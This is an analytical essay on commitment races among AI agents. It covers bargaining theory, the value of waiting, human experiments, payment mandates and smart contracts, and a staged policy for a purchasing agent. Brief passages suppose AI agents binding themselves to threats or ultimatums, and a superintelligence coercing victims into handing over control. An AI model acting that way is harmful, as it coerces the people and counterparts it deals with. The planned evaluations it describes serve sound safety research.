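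Another participant suggested a way to avoid the flaw. An agent that refuses an offer from a simple machine that cannot change its demand punishes whoever chose to build or become that machine. If unfair bargainers often used such machines, others would come to suspect all of them and refuse their demands, and the tactic would stop working. The author thought this might be a better account than his own. It requires the builder's choice to have depended somehow on the refusal, even if the builder was too simple to simulate the agent that refused. He came to think this was possible, because a complex mind may make its decisions with simpler procedures that a simpler mind can predict.

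### Why skill at other problems may not carry over

DiGiovanni agrees that people can leave some of these questions to advanced AI, but fewer than his critics think. He argues that commitment races are subtle and unlike most problems that a generally intelligent system will have met. Being good at single-agent tasks or collective action problems does not imply being good at commitment races. He therefore considers it complacent to assume that early AGI would certainly handle them better than human specialists.

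The Prisoner's Dilemma, which led Yudkowsky to his optimism, shows why the skills differ. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Agents that can read each other's code have an obvious target in mutual cooperation, the symmetric outcome that is best for both. But B could submit a program that defects unless A accepts a lottery in which A cooperates while B defects 60% of the time, and both cooperate otherwise. A would average 1.2 and B 4.2. Since 1.2 is still more than the 1 A would get from mutual defection, an agent that has only learned to escape mutual defection may accept.

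Agents that can choose among such lotteries are bargaining over a division, and the even split stands out only because the game is symmetric. When the two sides have different needs and fallbacks, several outcomes can look like the natural compromise. An agent can therefore solve every symmetric game in training without having to decide what is fair.

Human experience gives some evidence on this point. One participant in the discussion knew of groups that had fallen into permanent mutual punishment because they were following slightly different principles. The people in them were trying to be rational, and some were drawing on the same theories of how ideal agents should cooperate. Kokotajlo became more cautious after several commitments that had seemed good to him turned out to be dangerous. Someone proposed that agents commit to a procedure instead of a share. They would first agree with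 each new partner on a picture of the world, then apply an accepted bargaining rule to it. Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable but wanted a stronger reason to believe it was safe. These are anecdotes, but they concern intelligent people who knew about the trap.

A self-improving AI system may not fix a bad approach to bargaining as it fixes its other faults, because, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. Suppose A refuses an offer of 40 units out of 100 and gets nothing. An agent that judges each choice by its own consequences will count this as a loss of 40 units. An agent that judges whole policies may consider the loss worthwhile because the policy of refusing such offers brings better ones elsewhere. Each can take the same result as confirming its own approach. Evidence eventually exposes a wrong forecast, but it may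 not expose a bad approach to decisions, because the approach also determines which results count as failures.

DiGiovanni adds that there may be no right answer that all advanced systems would converge on, or that they may not converge in time for their most important decisions. Well-informed people still disagree about the basic thought experiments of decision theory. Some who think able agents will cope hope that such agents will reason alike, foresee this, and so settle on compatible demands. But an agent that can make its reasoning differ from its counterpart's has an incentive to do so if it is confident enough that the counterpart will yield.

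He also points out that humans might make the first consequential mistakes. Developers could make a bad decision about bargaining and build it into early AGI, for example by training a system to follow one fair policy without any protection against counterparts with a different idea of fairness. For AI systems that try to do what people want, one easy precaution is to instruct them to be careful with such problems and to consult people first. The people they consult would need to understand the problems too.

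The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless agrees with much of the optimists' view. It thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off, even if nobody intervenes. It is not overwhelmingly confident, because it is unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. So its disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about how much a small chance of failure should matter when the conflicts could be catastrophic.

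### Learning to bargain from people

Kokotajlo describes how a very able system could still bargain naively. Experts asked today to explain rationality would mostly offer textbook theories in which an agent chooses its best response to what others do. Developers might build an agent on such a theory, or a young system might absorb it from its surroundings. The theory works well for an agent acting alone and in many situations with several agents, so the system might do well for a long time without any reason to abandon it. By the time it could redesign itself, it might already be thinking about commitment races in the way that makes them destructive.

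Even so, he expects AI systems to do better than people, and he thinks people do tolerably well. If advanced AI systems were only as good at this as humans, he would expect them to talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually create norms and a stable government. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

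This example is better evidence for the value of institutions than for individual wisdom. A third party far more powerful than the kidnappers makes the threat unprofitable, while the victims' families have not learned to refuse ransoms. The first AI systems with strong commitment ability might have no such third party above them.

Wei Dai is less impressed by how people handle threats. He notes that governments often negotiate with terrorists and that many people give in to empty threats. An AI system that learned from people, or deferred to them, might inherit these weaknesses, and it would face threats unlike any that people have dealt with. He also expects exploitation to become harsher. Someone who exploits people today has to keep them alive to work and cannot make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI with its goals and hand over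 control.

Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He thinks that if AI systems end up in a terrible conflict, there is a good chance, possibly more than even, that it will be because they deferred to human judgement. There is another large chance that it will be because people built naive calculators, knowingly or not. He did not accept that learning from people limits a system to human performance. He argued that this depends on how the system learns, and that in principle it could use the historical record to become better than its teachers. That record includes norms of fairness from various cultures, which let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding bullies, and it shows how well these norms worked when people who held different ones met.

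Raw power might also make bargaining skill less important. One participant argued that a threat can't get more out of its target than the target would lose if the threat were carried out. A side strong enough to do enormous harm can probably take what it wants without bargaining, so blackmail would matter mainly between parties of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating. Kokotajlo agreed that this might hold on Earth if one AI system pulled far ahead, but agents that can commit would still face some pressure to do so early. The argument is least reassuring when several companies or countries have AI systems of similar ability, each able to do great damage.

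### Testing the view on AI models

If general ability brings bargaining wisdom, more capable AI models should make demands that better fit what their counterparts will accept. They should also find out what the other side values before committing, and leave themselves a way to avoid a clash when they cannot find out. Higher scores in programming or mathematics would not settle the question, because the dispute is about whether those skills carry over to bargaining.

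So far the Center on Long-Term Risk has reported only what it calls anecdotal evidence on this point. Its April 2026 agenda described current models as mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though helpful with some conceptual tasks. The agenda did not name the models or count their errors. This counts slightly against the idea that general ability brings bargaining wisdom by itself. But safe Pareto improvements are a small and recent research topic, so models have had little to learn from. Explaining the theory is also a different skill from bargaining sensibly, since people who settle a dispute by tossing a coin seldom know the theory behind it.

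The group plans more systematic tests, some of which will look at behaviour. In those, a model fails if it makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, even when a user asks for that commitment. It also fails if it does not suggest such an improvement in a situation that clearly calls for one.

Other tests will examine the reasoning behind the behaviour. Given the definitions, a model should be able to say whether an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. It may reject one for a good reason, but not because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives. The group will also check whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. A model could sound wise while treating an open problem as settled, and a developer who trusted it might lock in the wrong answer.

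The test most directly relevant to the order of the two abilities gives a model a high-stakes decision and enough time and tools to investigate. The model fails if it commits without first gathering relevant information about ways to make conflict less harmful, despite having a clear reason to gather it. This would measure something close to knowing when not to commit. It would not measure whether the model asks what its counterpart values or considers fair, because the group's tests cover one family of bargaining methods, not bargaining in general.

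The group plans to start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to sub-agents, and then to richer environments. It mentions MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games for studying unethical behaviour; Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can also invest in their people's welfare; and Project Kahn, which simulates nuclear crises. The later settings matter because a model that explains a clash correctly in conversation may still issue an ultimatum when it is playing to win.

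DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, gives further guidance on running these tests, including his rough sense of which failures are unambiguous. The group expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to later ones. Because the tests count only clear failures, a low failure rate could mean that a model bargains wisely or that its mistakes were the kind experts still argue about.

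Searching for failures is not enough to test the view that able agents will cope. Researchers would also have to give weaker and stronger models the same negotiations and see whether the stronger ones make fewer rash commitments. Some of the negotiations would need to be ones where committing early is the right choice, because otherwise a model that always refused to bind itself would score perfectly, even though it would lose deals like those between the two great powers in Forethought's example. Researchers would also have to vary the counterparts, since a policy that does well against agents that give in may cause a disaster against agents that don't. The group's agenda has no information on how often current models bind themselves rashly, or whether stronger ones do so less.

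The group is, however, developing a benchmark to track progress on a related skill, research on safe Pareto improvements. Its tasks include telling important objections from superficially plausible ones, finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims, and reproducing results that the group has not published, so that a model cannot simply recall them. Good scores would support one version of the optimistic view, in which AI assistants help people solve the problem before anyone gives powerful agents the ability to commit. But people often cannot quickly check whether this kind of reasoning is correct, so the group wants to learn which tasks it can trust models to complete alone, and at which steps models should check with people. It also plans to collect examples of arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws, since a capable assistant could produce many of these before it produced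 a solution.

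## Which kinds of ignorance make early commitment harmful

The case for wisdom first and the case for commitment first concern different kinds of ignorance. Kokotajlo's toddler doesn't know what candy is worth or how her parents will respond, so she would be better off learning this before committing. The two great powers in Forethought's model don't know which of them will win, which is why both are willing to share.

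An agent that commits early may not know others' values, their fairness norms, its own future strength, or the commitments others have made. Learning each of these before committing has a different effect.

### Others' values and fairness norms

Suppose A and B have 10 units of land and 10 units of water to divide. A values each unit of land at 3 and each unit of water at 1, while B's values are the reverse. If they bind themselves to an equal split of both before they learn these values, each ends up with 20. If they learn first, A takes the land, B takes the water, and each gets 30. An irrevocable early agreement would have ruled out this better deal.

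*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists a way to measure such losses. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the problem as deciding whether to develop land irreversibly before knowing how valuable it will be in its natural state. The value of waiting is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the average result of the choice that looks best now. It is never negative, even for someone who does not mind risk.

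The same calculation applies to a binding demand. Suppose A will divide 100 units with B and gets 20 if they fail to agree. B's fallback is worth 10 with 80% probability and 30 otherwise, and B accepts any offer that matches its fallback. A demand for 70 always succeeds, but A demands 90 because that averages 76, even though B refuses when its fallback is 30. If A could learn B's fallback first, it would demand 90 or 70 accordingly and average 86. Waiting is therefore worth 10 units to A, all from deals that a demand for 90 would have lost.

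Fisher adds that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and remains free to act on it. The OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis likewise lists the chance to gather new information as a condition for waiting to have value. This limits the case for waiting until agents have mastered what DiGiovanni calls wisdom concepts, because delay gains nothing if nobody can make progress on those concepts before the decision is due.

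Learning about fairness norms also tends to help both sides, because each can avoid offers that the other would refuse on principle. But knowing the norms doesn't settle which one to use, and Stastny and colleagues found that the more flexible agent is easier to exploit. Learning norms can therefore lead to a deal that gives the larger share to the side that learned less.

### One's own future strength

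Information about who will be strong can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want. In an example from Forethought, one of two parties will have 100 units and the other 25, with equal odds of either being the stronger. Each values an amount at its square root, so without a deal each expects a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, the same as from a guaranteed 56.25 units. An agreement to share equally guarantees each of them 62.5 units. But if somebody announces the outcome before they sign, the side due to get 100 units has no reason to share. Each would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units to delay the announcement until after they sign.

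Hirshleifer (1971) made the general point, now called the Hirshleifer effect, in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He showed that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had finished trading, after which the announcement does them no harm. He also noted that early information may help people produce more, which can make up for the lost insurance. In the example above, it would have to let each side produce about 5.6 extra units. Signing first and learning afterwards would give both sides the insurance and any extra production that was still possible.

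These results are consistent with Arrow and Fisher, where learning can only help the developer because the land does not react. A bargaining counterpart, however, may react by refusing terms it would have signed the day before. Learning about strength can still help when the parties disagree about the odds of winning, as Russia and Japan did before they went to war in 1904.

### Others' commitments

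An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own can avoid making an incompatible one, but only by accepting the other side's terms. Once a commitment exists, checking for it helps both agents. But an agent that expects others to check and yield has more reason to commit, which starts the race that Kokotajlo describes.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studied a related game in which one player claims some resources and the other, who sees the claim imperfectly, accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though the players know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as the responder sees the claim less precisely. When both players make claims, each does better if the other sees her claim more precisely. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both players know what she saw, but may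 not be able to deter them when only she knows. Bargaining agents could therefore reduce conflict by keeping a shared record of their commitments, in addition to learning about one another's values.

### How much risk of an unwise deal is worth taking

The two powers in Forethought's model would like to sign a deal before they learn who is stronger, but they might agree to foolish terms because they don't yet understand each other's values and norms. The model offers a rough way to compare signing now, with a probability *q* that unwise terms wreck the deal, with waiting until the powers are wiser, by which time one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. The surplus from a deal is 9,800 units at even odds and 6,016 at odds of 90 to 10.

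If a wrecked deal leaves no surplus, signing now yields 9,800(1 − *q*) on average. This is more than 6,016 as long as *q* is below 1 − 6,016/9,800, or about 39%. If a wreck also costs 10,000 units, perhaps because it leads to a war, the average falls to 9,800(1 − *q*) − 10,000*q*, and the limit becomes 3,784/19,800, or about 19%. Forethought does not make this calculation. It combines Forethought's surpluses with several further assumptions:

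- Waiting removes the risk of unwise terms completely.
- The stronger side still signs after the odds have shifted.
- The shift is equally likely to favour either side.
- Only the total surplus matters, whoever receives it.

The limit depends heavily on how far the odds move while the two sides are learning.

| Odds after waiting | Surplus after waiting | Highest acceptable risk if a wreck leaves nothing | Highest acceptable risk if a wreck also costs 10,000 |
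|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 9,709 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 80 to 20 | 8,409 | 14% | 7% |
| 90 to 10 | 6,016 | 39% | 19% |
| 99 to 1 | 879 | 91% | 45% |

If the powers could understand each other better before the odds moved past 60 to 40, they should wait unless the risk of foolish terms was below 1%. If waiting only halved that risk, the two limits for odds of 90 to 10 would rise to about 56% and 32%.

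However, the fall in surplus overstates the loss from waiting. The surplus shrinks mainly because the leading side will no longer accept less than 3,981 units, but all 10,000 units are still there to share. In the powers' own logarithmic utilities, an even split now is worth 3.70 to each, and the race is worth 2. If they wait and then divide the surplus evenly, each can expect 3.66. If a wreck only sends them back to the race, they should sign now only when the probability of a wreck is below about 2%.

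The acceptable risk rises quickly if the leader might refuse to deal later. With a 30% chance that waiting loses the agreement altogether, the acceptable risk is about 32%. So on the powers' own valuation, the case for signing early depends mostly on the chance that the leader will later refuse.

### Why well-informed bargainers still collide

Even agents that understand each other's values and norms may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes moves that deceive the other side about the facts from purely tactical moves. A well-informed agent is harder to deceive, but a visible commitment can still force it to concede.

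Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models two bargainers who announce their demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each learns its own penalty for backing down, but not the other's, and decides whether to do so. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) explains that every equilibrium of this model carries some risk of disagreement when high penalties are unlikely. When high penalties are likely, the bargainers can typically settle on compatible demands, because asking for too much would very likely end in deadlock. A bargainer who expects the other to be able to back down is tempted to ask for too much.

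Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found a harsher result in 2008 for commitment attempts that sometimes fail. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each can try to commit to demanding all 100, with a 50% chance of success. If only one succeeds, it gets everything. If both succeed, they get nothing, and if neither does, they split the units evenly.

If B tries to commit, A averages 25 by staying flexible, because it gets 50 when B fails and nothing when B succeeds. A averages 37.5 by trying too. If B doesn't try, A averages 75 by trying and gets 50 by staying flexible. So each side does better by trying, regardless of what the other does, and a quarter of the time both commitments succeed and collide. Both would do better if neither tried, since each would get 50, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each attempt succeeded 90% of the time, they would collide in 81% of cases and each would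 average 9.5.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the two bargainers know everything about each other except whether their attempts to commit will succeed. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on this work, describes their result as showing that aggressive and incompatible commitments may be unavoidable when the parties can attempt them only before negotiations start. If the attempts never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes: one side takes the whole surplus, the other side does, or conflict is highly probable.

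By contrast, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that bargaining is typically efficient when both sides know the costs of backing down and can choose whether to do so. Commitments then affect only who gets what. This suggests that developers should worry more about whether agents can tell which commitments will hold than about how well agents understand each other.

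Commitments that don't last may do less damage. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random. The bargainers begin with incompatible offers, each waits for the other's commitment to lapse, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse faster. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, found that outcomes approach a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero. This supports introducing commitment ability in small amounts, though in Crawford's model even a little can cause some disagreements.

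Collisions also depend on how many parties must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below a threshold. It proves that when a proposal needs everyone's consent, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

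### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how 288 students in Jena, Germany, used the power to commit. In each of 16 rounds, participants bargained over 12 euros with a new partner. The proposer offered a split, and the responder set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. One group played this ordinary Ultimatum Game. In a second group, the responder could first bind herself to refuse anything below a stated amount. In a third, both players could bind themselves, without seeing each other's choice.

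A purely self-interested responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, since the proposer can get only 2 without a deal. No responder demanded that much, and the demands they committed to averaged about 6.4 euros, close to an even split. By the final rounds, pairs reached agreement more often than in the ordinary game, by 21 percentage points when the responder could commit and by 26 when both could. By then, responders also earned over 2 euros more than in the ordinary game, while proposers earned about the same.

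The ability to commit made these people better at bargaining, although the models of collision predict the opposite. When both could commit, nearly all commitments in the late rounds were to 5 or 6 euros. But the participants were dividing money, so they could easily see an even split, and they probably shared a norm that favoured it. Two AI agents negotiating for parties with different needs may have no such obvious answer.

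When both players could commit, agreement also rose by about 2 percentage points per round as participants learned what others would demand. They could learn by committing because each mistake cost only a few euros. Developers could likewise let agents make binding commitments in low-stakes settings before the agents bargain wisely. But what the agents learn about even splits of small sums may not carry over to large, unequal negotiations.

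Chlaß and Miettinen think a concern for equal opportunity, or a readiness to return kind and unkind treatment, may explain the restraint. A responder who leaves the proposer some room to choose has less reason to fear a spiteful offer. A questionnaire on moral reasoning gave some support to the equal-opportunity explanation.

In 2001, Fershtman and Gneezy found that people in an ultimatum game did better by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, whether they were proposing or responding. An AI agent negotiating for someone would be a delegate of this kind. But the study didn't let both sides bind themselves at once, so it could not show how often two delegates would commit to incompatible demands.

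In 2024, Chen and colleagues let responders choose both a demand and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, yet responders often chose partial ones. Responders' commitments did not change when they learned what the proposer had committed to. Kokotajlo's argument relies on agents that give way to the commitments they discover, which these responders don't seem to have done.

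### When understanding sharpens a threat

The students knew exactly how little their partners would get without a deal, and most of them made little use of that knowledge. A purely self-interested agent would have taken 10 of the 12 euros. An agent that doesn't value fairness can still know that people do, so learning more about its counterpart may only help it demand more.

The earlier demand example shows this if B's fallback is equally likely to be 10 or 30. A demand for 90 would now average only 55, so A makes the safe demand of 70. If A learns B's fallback first, it demands 90 when the fallback is 10 and 70 when it is 30, for an average of 80. A again gains 10 units by learning, but no extra deals are made, so the whole gain comes from B, whose average falls from 30 to 20. Learning helped the pair in the first version because it stopped A from making reckless demands, but here A was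 already cautious.

Learning what the other agent values can also make a threat worthwhile. Suppose A owns three objects, one worth 30 to it and two worth 3 each, and B can't tell which is which. B can bind itself to destroy an object unless A pays 20, and carrying out the threat would cost B 12. A pays only to save the valuable object. If B picked an object at random, it would gain 20 a third of the time and lose 12 otherwise, for an average loss of about 1.3. B therefore makes no threat. Once it knows which object A values at 30, it can expect to gain 20 by threatening that one.

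A fact about agent A's values can help agent B both offer A a good trade and threaten A. Even if A wants B to know only enough to trade, B may be unable to learn that much without also learning enough to make threats. This weakens the case for teaching agents about each other's values before they can commit, unless something else restrains the threats they could then make.

### Learning values first and strength last

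These findings suggest an order between the first two positions, in which agents learn about each other's values and fairness norms, then commit, and only afterwards find out which of them is stronger. They would keep the gains from mutual insurance and avoid many of the foolish terms. None of the works discussed here proposes this order, and it depends on agents being able to learn about values and norms without learning who is stronger.

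In Forethought's model, each side can easily know that the other has logarithmic utility without knowing who will win. Real parties, however, often learn about others' values by watching them bargain, and a party that accepts a poor offer may care little about the matter or may be weak. Studying an agent's source code could reveal its values, abilities and existing commitments all at once. An intermediary that both sides trusted might answer only agreed questions about the code, but somebody would have to build it before negotiations began.

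"Values" would also have to mean what the other side wants now. The deal between Forethought's Ava and Ben depends on a moral question they haven't settled, so they would lose it if they waited for the answer, just as the two powers would lose theirs by waiting to see who was stronger.

Learning takes time, and each side's odds may change meanwhile. One response is to sign early and revise later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove to be. But Forethought warns that if one side is stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of the benefit of signing early will disappear. A narrower clause could void the deal only if a later AI model, chosen by agreement between both sides, judged that the deal was poorly conceived when they made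 it. This would let the parties correct their misunderstandings without reopening the question of who was ahead.

Each side also has a strong reason to find out early who will be stronger. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone has 100 units of corn this year and will have either 200 or 80 next year. If only one person learns which it will be, he can trade on that before prices change. This is worth as much to him as having 40% more corn in both years, or nearly twice as much corn if he can also speculate on the price change. If everyone learns at once, prices adjust and nobody gains.

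Suspecting that the other side has secret knowledge could be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose B thinks that A may already know whether it will end up with 100 units or 25. An A that knew would offer to share equally only if it was about to get 25, so B should take the offer as a sign that its own prospects are good, and refuse. To sign a deal before learning who is stronger, each side must be able to show that it doesn't already know.

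## Whether the order can be controlled, and what a policy on enabling commitment would contain

Developers can choose when agents gain the ability to commit only if agents don't already have it, and by 2026 many do in some form. An agent with access to a payment card, a blockchain wallet or a company's files can take actions it cannot undo, though most of these bind it less firmly than the self-modifying code in Kokotajlo's commitment race.

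### What agents can already bind themselves to

Payment mandates are the best documented case. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced a standard for them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys, announced in April that it would develop the standard further.

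The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets a user either approve a finalized purchase in person or sign an "open" mandate, which sets limits and lets the agent look for a purchase within them. When the agent finds one, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available.

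Several parties check the mandates. The merchant checks that the items fit the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment, sometimes along with the card network. These checks must run in deterministic code, because the specification treats any AI agent in the exchange as a potential attacker. An agent must also wait until one mandate is rejected before presenting another, so that it cannot buy the same thing twice.

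A mandate limits the agent much more than the user, who can always sign another with a higher ceiling. The specification leaves dispute handling to others. According to a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. AP2 is also new. In July 2026, *AP2*, a tracker from the software vendor Lumar, classed the protocol's adoption as early pilots.

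Still, a spending limit can act as a bargaining commitment. Suppose a sheet of plywood is worth $60 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. If the buyer's agent can show that it isn't authorized to pay more than $46, and the seller believes that nobody will raise the limit, the seller accepts $46. If the seller's agent also has a fixed minimum of $52, they don't trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would benefit both.

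AP2 makes this tactic difficult. The price limit goes to the companies that handle the payment, not to the merchant, and a merchant can ask the user to come back and approve a purchase personally. A merchant that expects the user to relent has little reason to respect the limit. But a merchant that processes its own payments could learn a customer's limit from one purchase and use it in the next.

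Smart contracts bind more tightly because the computers that run a blockchain execute the code, and nobody can normally reverse the result unless the code's author included a way to do so. An agent with a blockchain wallet could lock up a deposit that it loses if it backs down from a demand. AP2's documentation already includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402, a protocol commonly used for digital currency payments, without a person present. A smart contract is weaker when it depends on outside events, such as whether a delivery of plywood arrived, because somebody has to report them.

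The Center on Long-Term Risk gives sub-agents bound to auditable instructions as its example of a credible commitment, but the operator can usually stop or replace them. AP2 does not yet cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. *AAP* (2026), a July working document, proposes short-lived permissions that agents can pass on and that stop working everywhere within a fixed time after being withdrawn. Such a system would make delegation safer, but the sub-agents would be poor commitment devices because their owners could quickly call them off.

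Finally, an agent can bind itself without special technology by doing something irreversible. If it sells the last of its stock to one customer, it can no longer give in to another. It could also delete a key or publish a secret.

| How the agent binds itself | Who can check | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed payment mandate | The merchant and the companies handling the payment | The user can let it expire, return the goods or dispute the charge |
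| Smart contract | Anyone who can read the code on the blockchain | Nobody, unless the code provides a way out |
| Sub-agent with fixed instructions | A counterpart that can inspect the running program | Usually the operator |
| Irreversible action | Anyone who can observe it | Nobody |

AI agents can therefore gain the ability to commit through many separate mechanisms, some of which are already available. The payment mandate has the most checks but is also one of the easiest to undo, while no gatekeeper controls ordinary irreversible actions. A policy has to set limits for each mechanism separately.

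### Who could set the order

Developers influence agents through training and through the tools they connect. Anthropic, for example, has published reference code for shopping agents. The code can help build a cart before payment, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. An agent limited to that task cannot commit anyone to anything. But the companies that build on such code decide which tools to add, and anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can retrain it. A developer can therefore set the order for its own products, but can only set a default for products that others build on its models.

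Payment platforms can apply one rule to agents from many developers. For example, card networks could refuse payments that exceed what an agent's stage permits. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing specifications for purchases by agents. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised.

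Some platforms already give agents different levels of permission. The payments company Ant International certifies what an agent may do through an "Agent Trust Rating", according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. The rating covers an agent's identity and permissions, not how well it bargains. The draft standard in *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking industry body BIAN, would go further and block a dangerous instruction even when a human gives it.

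A platform can control only what passes through it, so a card network cannot stop an agent from signing a smart contract or deleting a file. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), a guide for merchants, predicts that no single protocol for purchases by agents will win. If so, agents turned away by one platform could move to another with looser rules. Ant, Mastercard and Visa have begun working on a common way to identify agents, but each network will keep its own process for deciding what to allow.

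Courts act later, by deciding which promises to enforce. Forethought notes that in most common law countries, people generally cannot sign away income they expect from a contract that does not yet exist. An agent could make such a promise on its user's behalf, but the other side could not rely on a court to enforce it. Courts can also release a party from a contract because of duress, mistake or extremely unfair terms, but not because of poor judgement alone.

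The law on acting for someone else was written for human representatives, such as estate agents, so its application to AI agents is unsettled. Courts have little power over states and cannot easily stop a smart contract from running, though they might order somebody to pay compensation afterwards. Together, these institutions could control the order fairly well for everyday purchases. They have much less control over powerful agents that can write their own commitment devices, and commitment races mainly concern those agents.

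### A staged policy for one purchasing agent

Nobody seems to have published a schedule for giving AI agents the ability to commit. The illustrative policy below adapts safeguards that Forethought proposed for people making early deals about the far future. Forethought suggests allowing the most promising and robust kinds of deals first and adding others gradually. It would let people make such deals only if they pass a test showing that they understand the stakes, and would ideally screen for good judgement over impulsiveness. It also suggests limits on how much anyone can stake, expiry dates, and ways to void deals that somebody badly misjudged.

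Suppose a furniture maker spends $1 million a year on materials and uses an AI agent to buy its plywood.

| Stage | Evidence of bargaining wisdom | What the agent may commit to | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Accurate records and quotes | Nothing, since a manager signs every order | The manager declines |
| Small orders | No bad order in 300 test negotiations, including some where the agent should ask first | $2,500 an order and $10,000 a month, with three named suppliers | The mandate expires monthly, and the firm can return goods |
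| Supply contracts | A good record on small orders, and accurate estimates of suppliers' alternatives and ideas of a fair price | Six months and $50,000 | The firm pays 20% to leave |
| Fallback clauses | Can tell which clauses would reward a stubborn supplier | One month's supply if talks on a longer contract fail | Each clause works once |
| Final offers | Checks for the supplier's commitments first, and knows when not to make a final offer | $100,000 in total over a year | Each offer lapses after 48 hours |

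While the agent is only drafting orders, it can ask suppliers about their costs, customers and delivery problems. It also predicts how each supplier will respond to an offer, and the manager compares the predictions with what happens. The firm can then use real negotiations to judge how wisely the agent bargains before the agent can bind the firm to anything.

The firm can calculate the limit for small orders from test results. If an agent makes bad orders at a rate *f*, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This is below 5% when *f* is more than about 3/*n*, so 300 tests without a bad order are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Suppose the firm will tolerate an average loss of $100 a month, the agent places four orders a month, and a bad order wastes the whole price. The limit is then 100/(4 × 0.01), or $2,500 an order. After 3,000 tests without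 a bad order, it could rise to $25,000.

The agent needs less evidence if the firm can exit the contract. By the same calculation, one $50,000 contract would require 1,500 clean tests if a mistake wasted all the money. If the firm can leave by paying 20%, a mistake costs at most $10,000, and 300 tests are enough. This holds only if the firm notices the mistake before it has paid for much of the plywood, which is a reason to build up a record on small orders first.

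The contract could also include a voiding clause like Forethought's, with a judge both sides choose in advance. The judge could void the contract if the agent had mistaken the price of a sheet for the price of a pallet, but not if the market price merely fell after signing. Forethought thinks AI could help judges distinguish such cases more fairly, but leaves open who would judge and by what standard.

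A fallback clause sets the terms that apply if negotiations fail. Suppose the furniture maker values each sheet at $60 and the supplier can produce it for $40. The supplier insists on $52 for a six-month contract, and the furniture maker's agent insists on $46. They would gain nothing without a clause that has the supplier deliver for a single month at last year's price of $50. Under that clause, each side gains $10 on every sheet delivered.

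Either side would have gained more by conceding than by holding out, so the clause doesn't reward stubbornness. Over six months, conceding would have brought the supplier $6 a sheet, or $36, and the furniture maker $8 a sheet, or $48. But if the clause renewed itself every month, refusing to concede would bring each side $60 over the same period. Each would then prefer the talks to fail, so the clause must apply only once.

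Final offers come last because two of them can collide. Before making one, the agent could run through a checklist. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to build one from a collection of scenarios in which early commitments rule out safe Pareto improvements. People and AI systems could then consult it before committing. The group hasn't settled what the list would contain, but its worries suggest some questions for the purchasing agent:

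- Has the supplier already made a commitment that the agent can check?
- If the supplier refuses, does the offer still allow the fallback?
- Would the agent have demanded the same price without the fallback to protect it?
- Can anyone change the commitment if the manager is unreachable?

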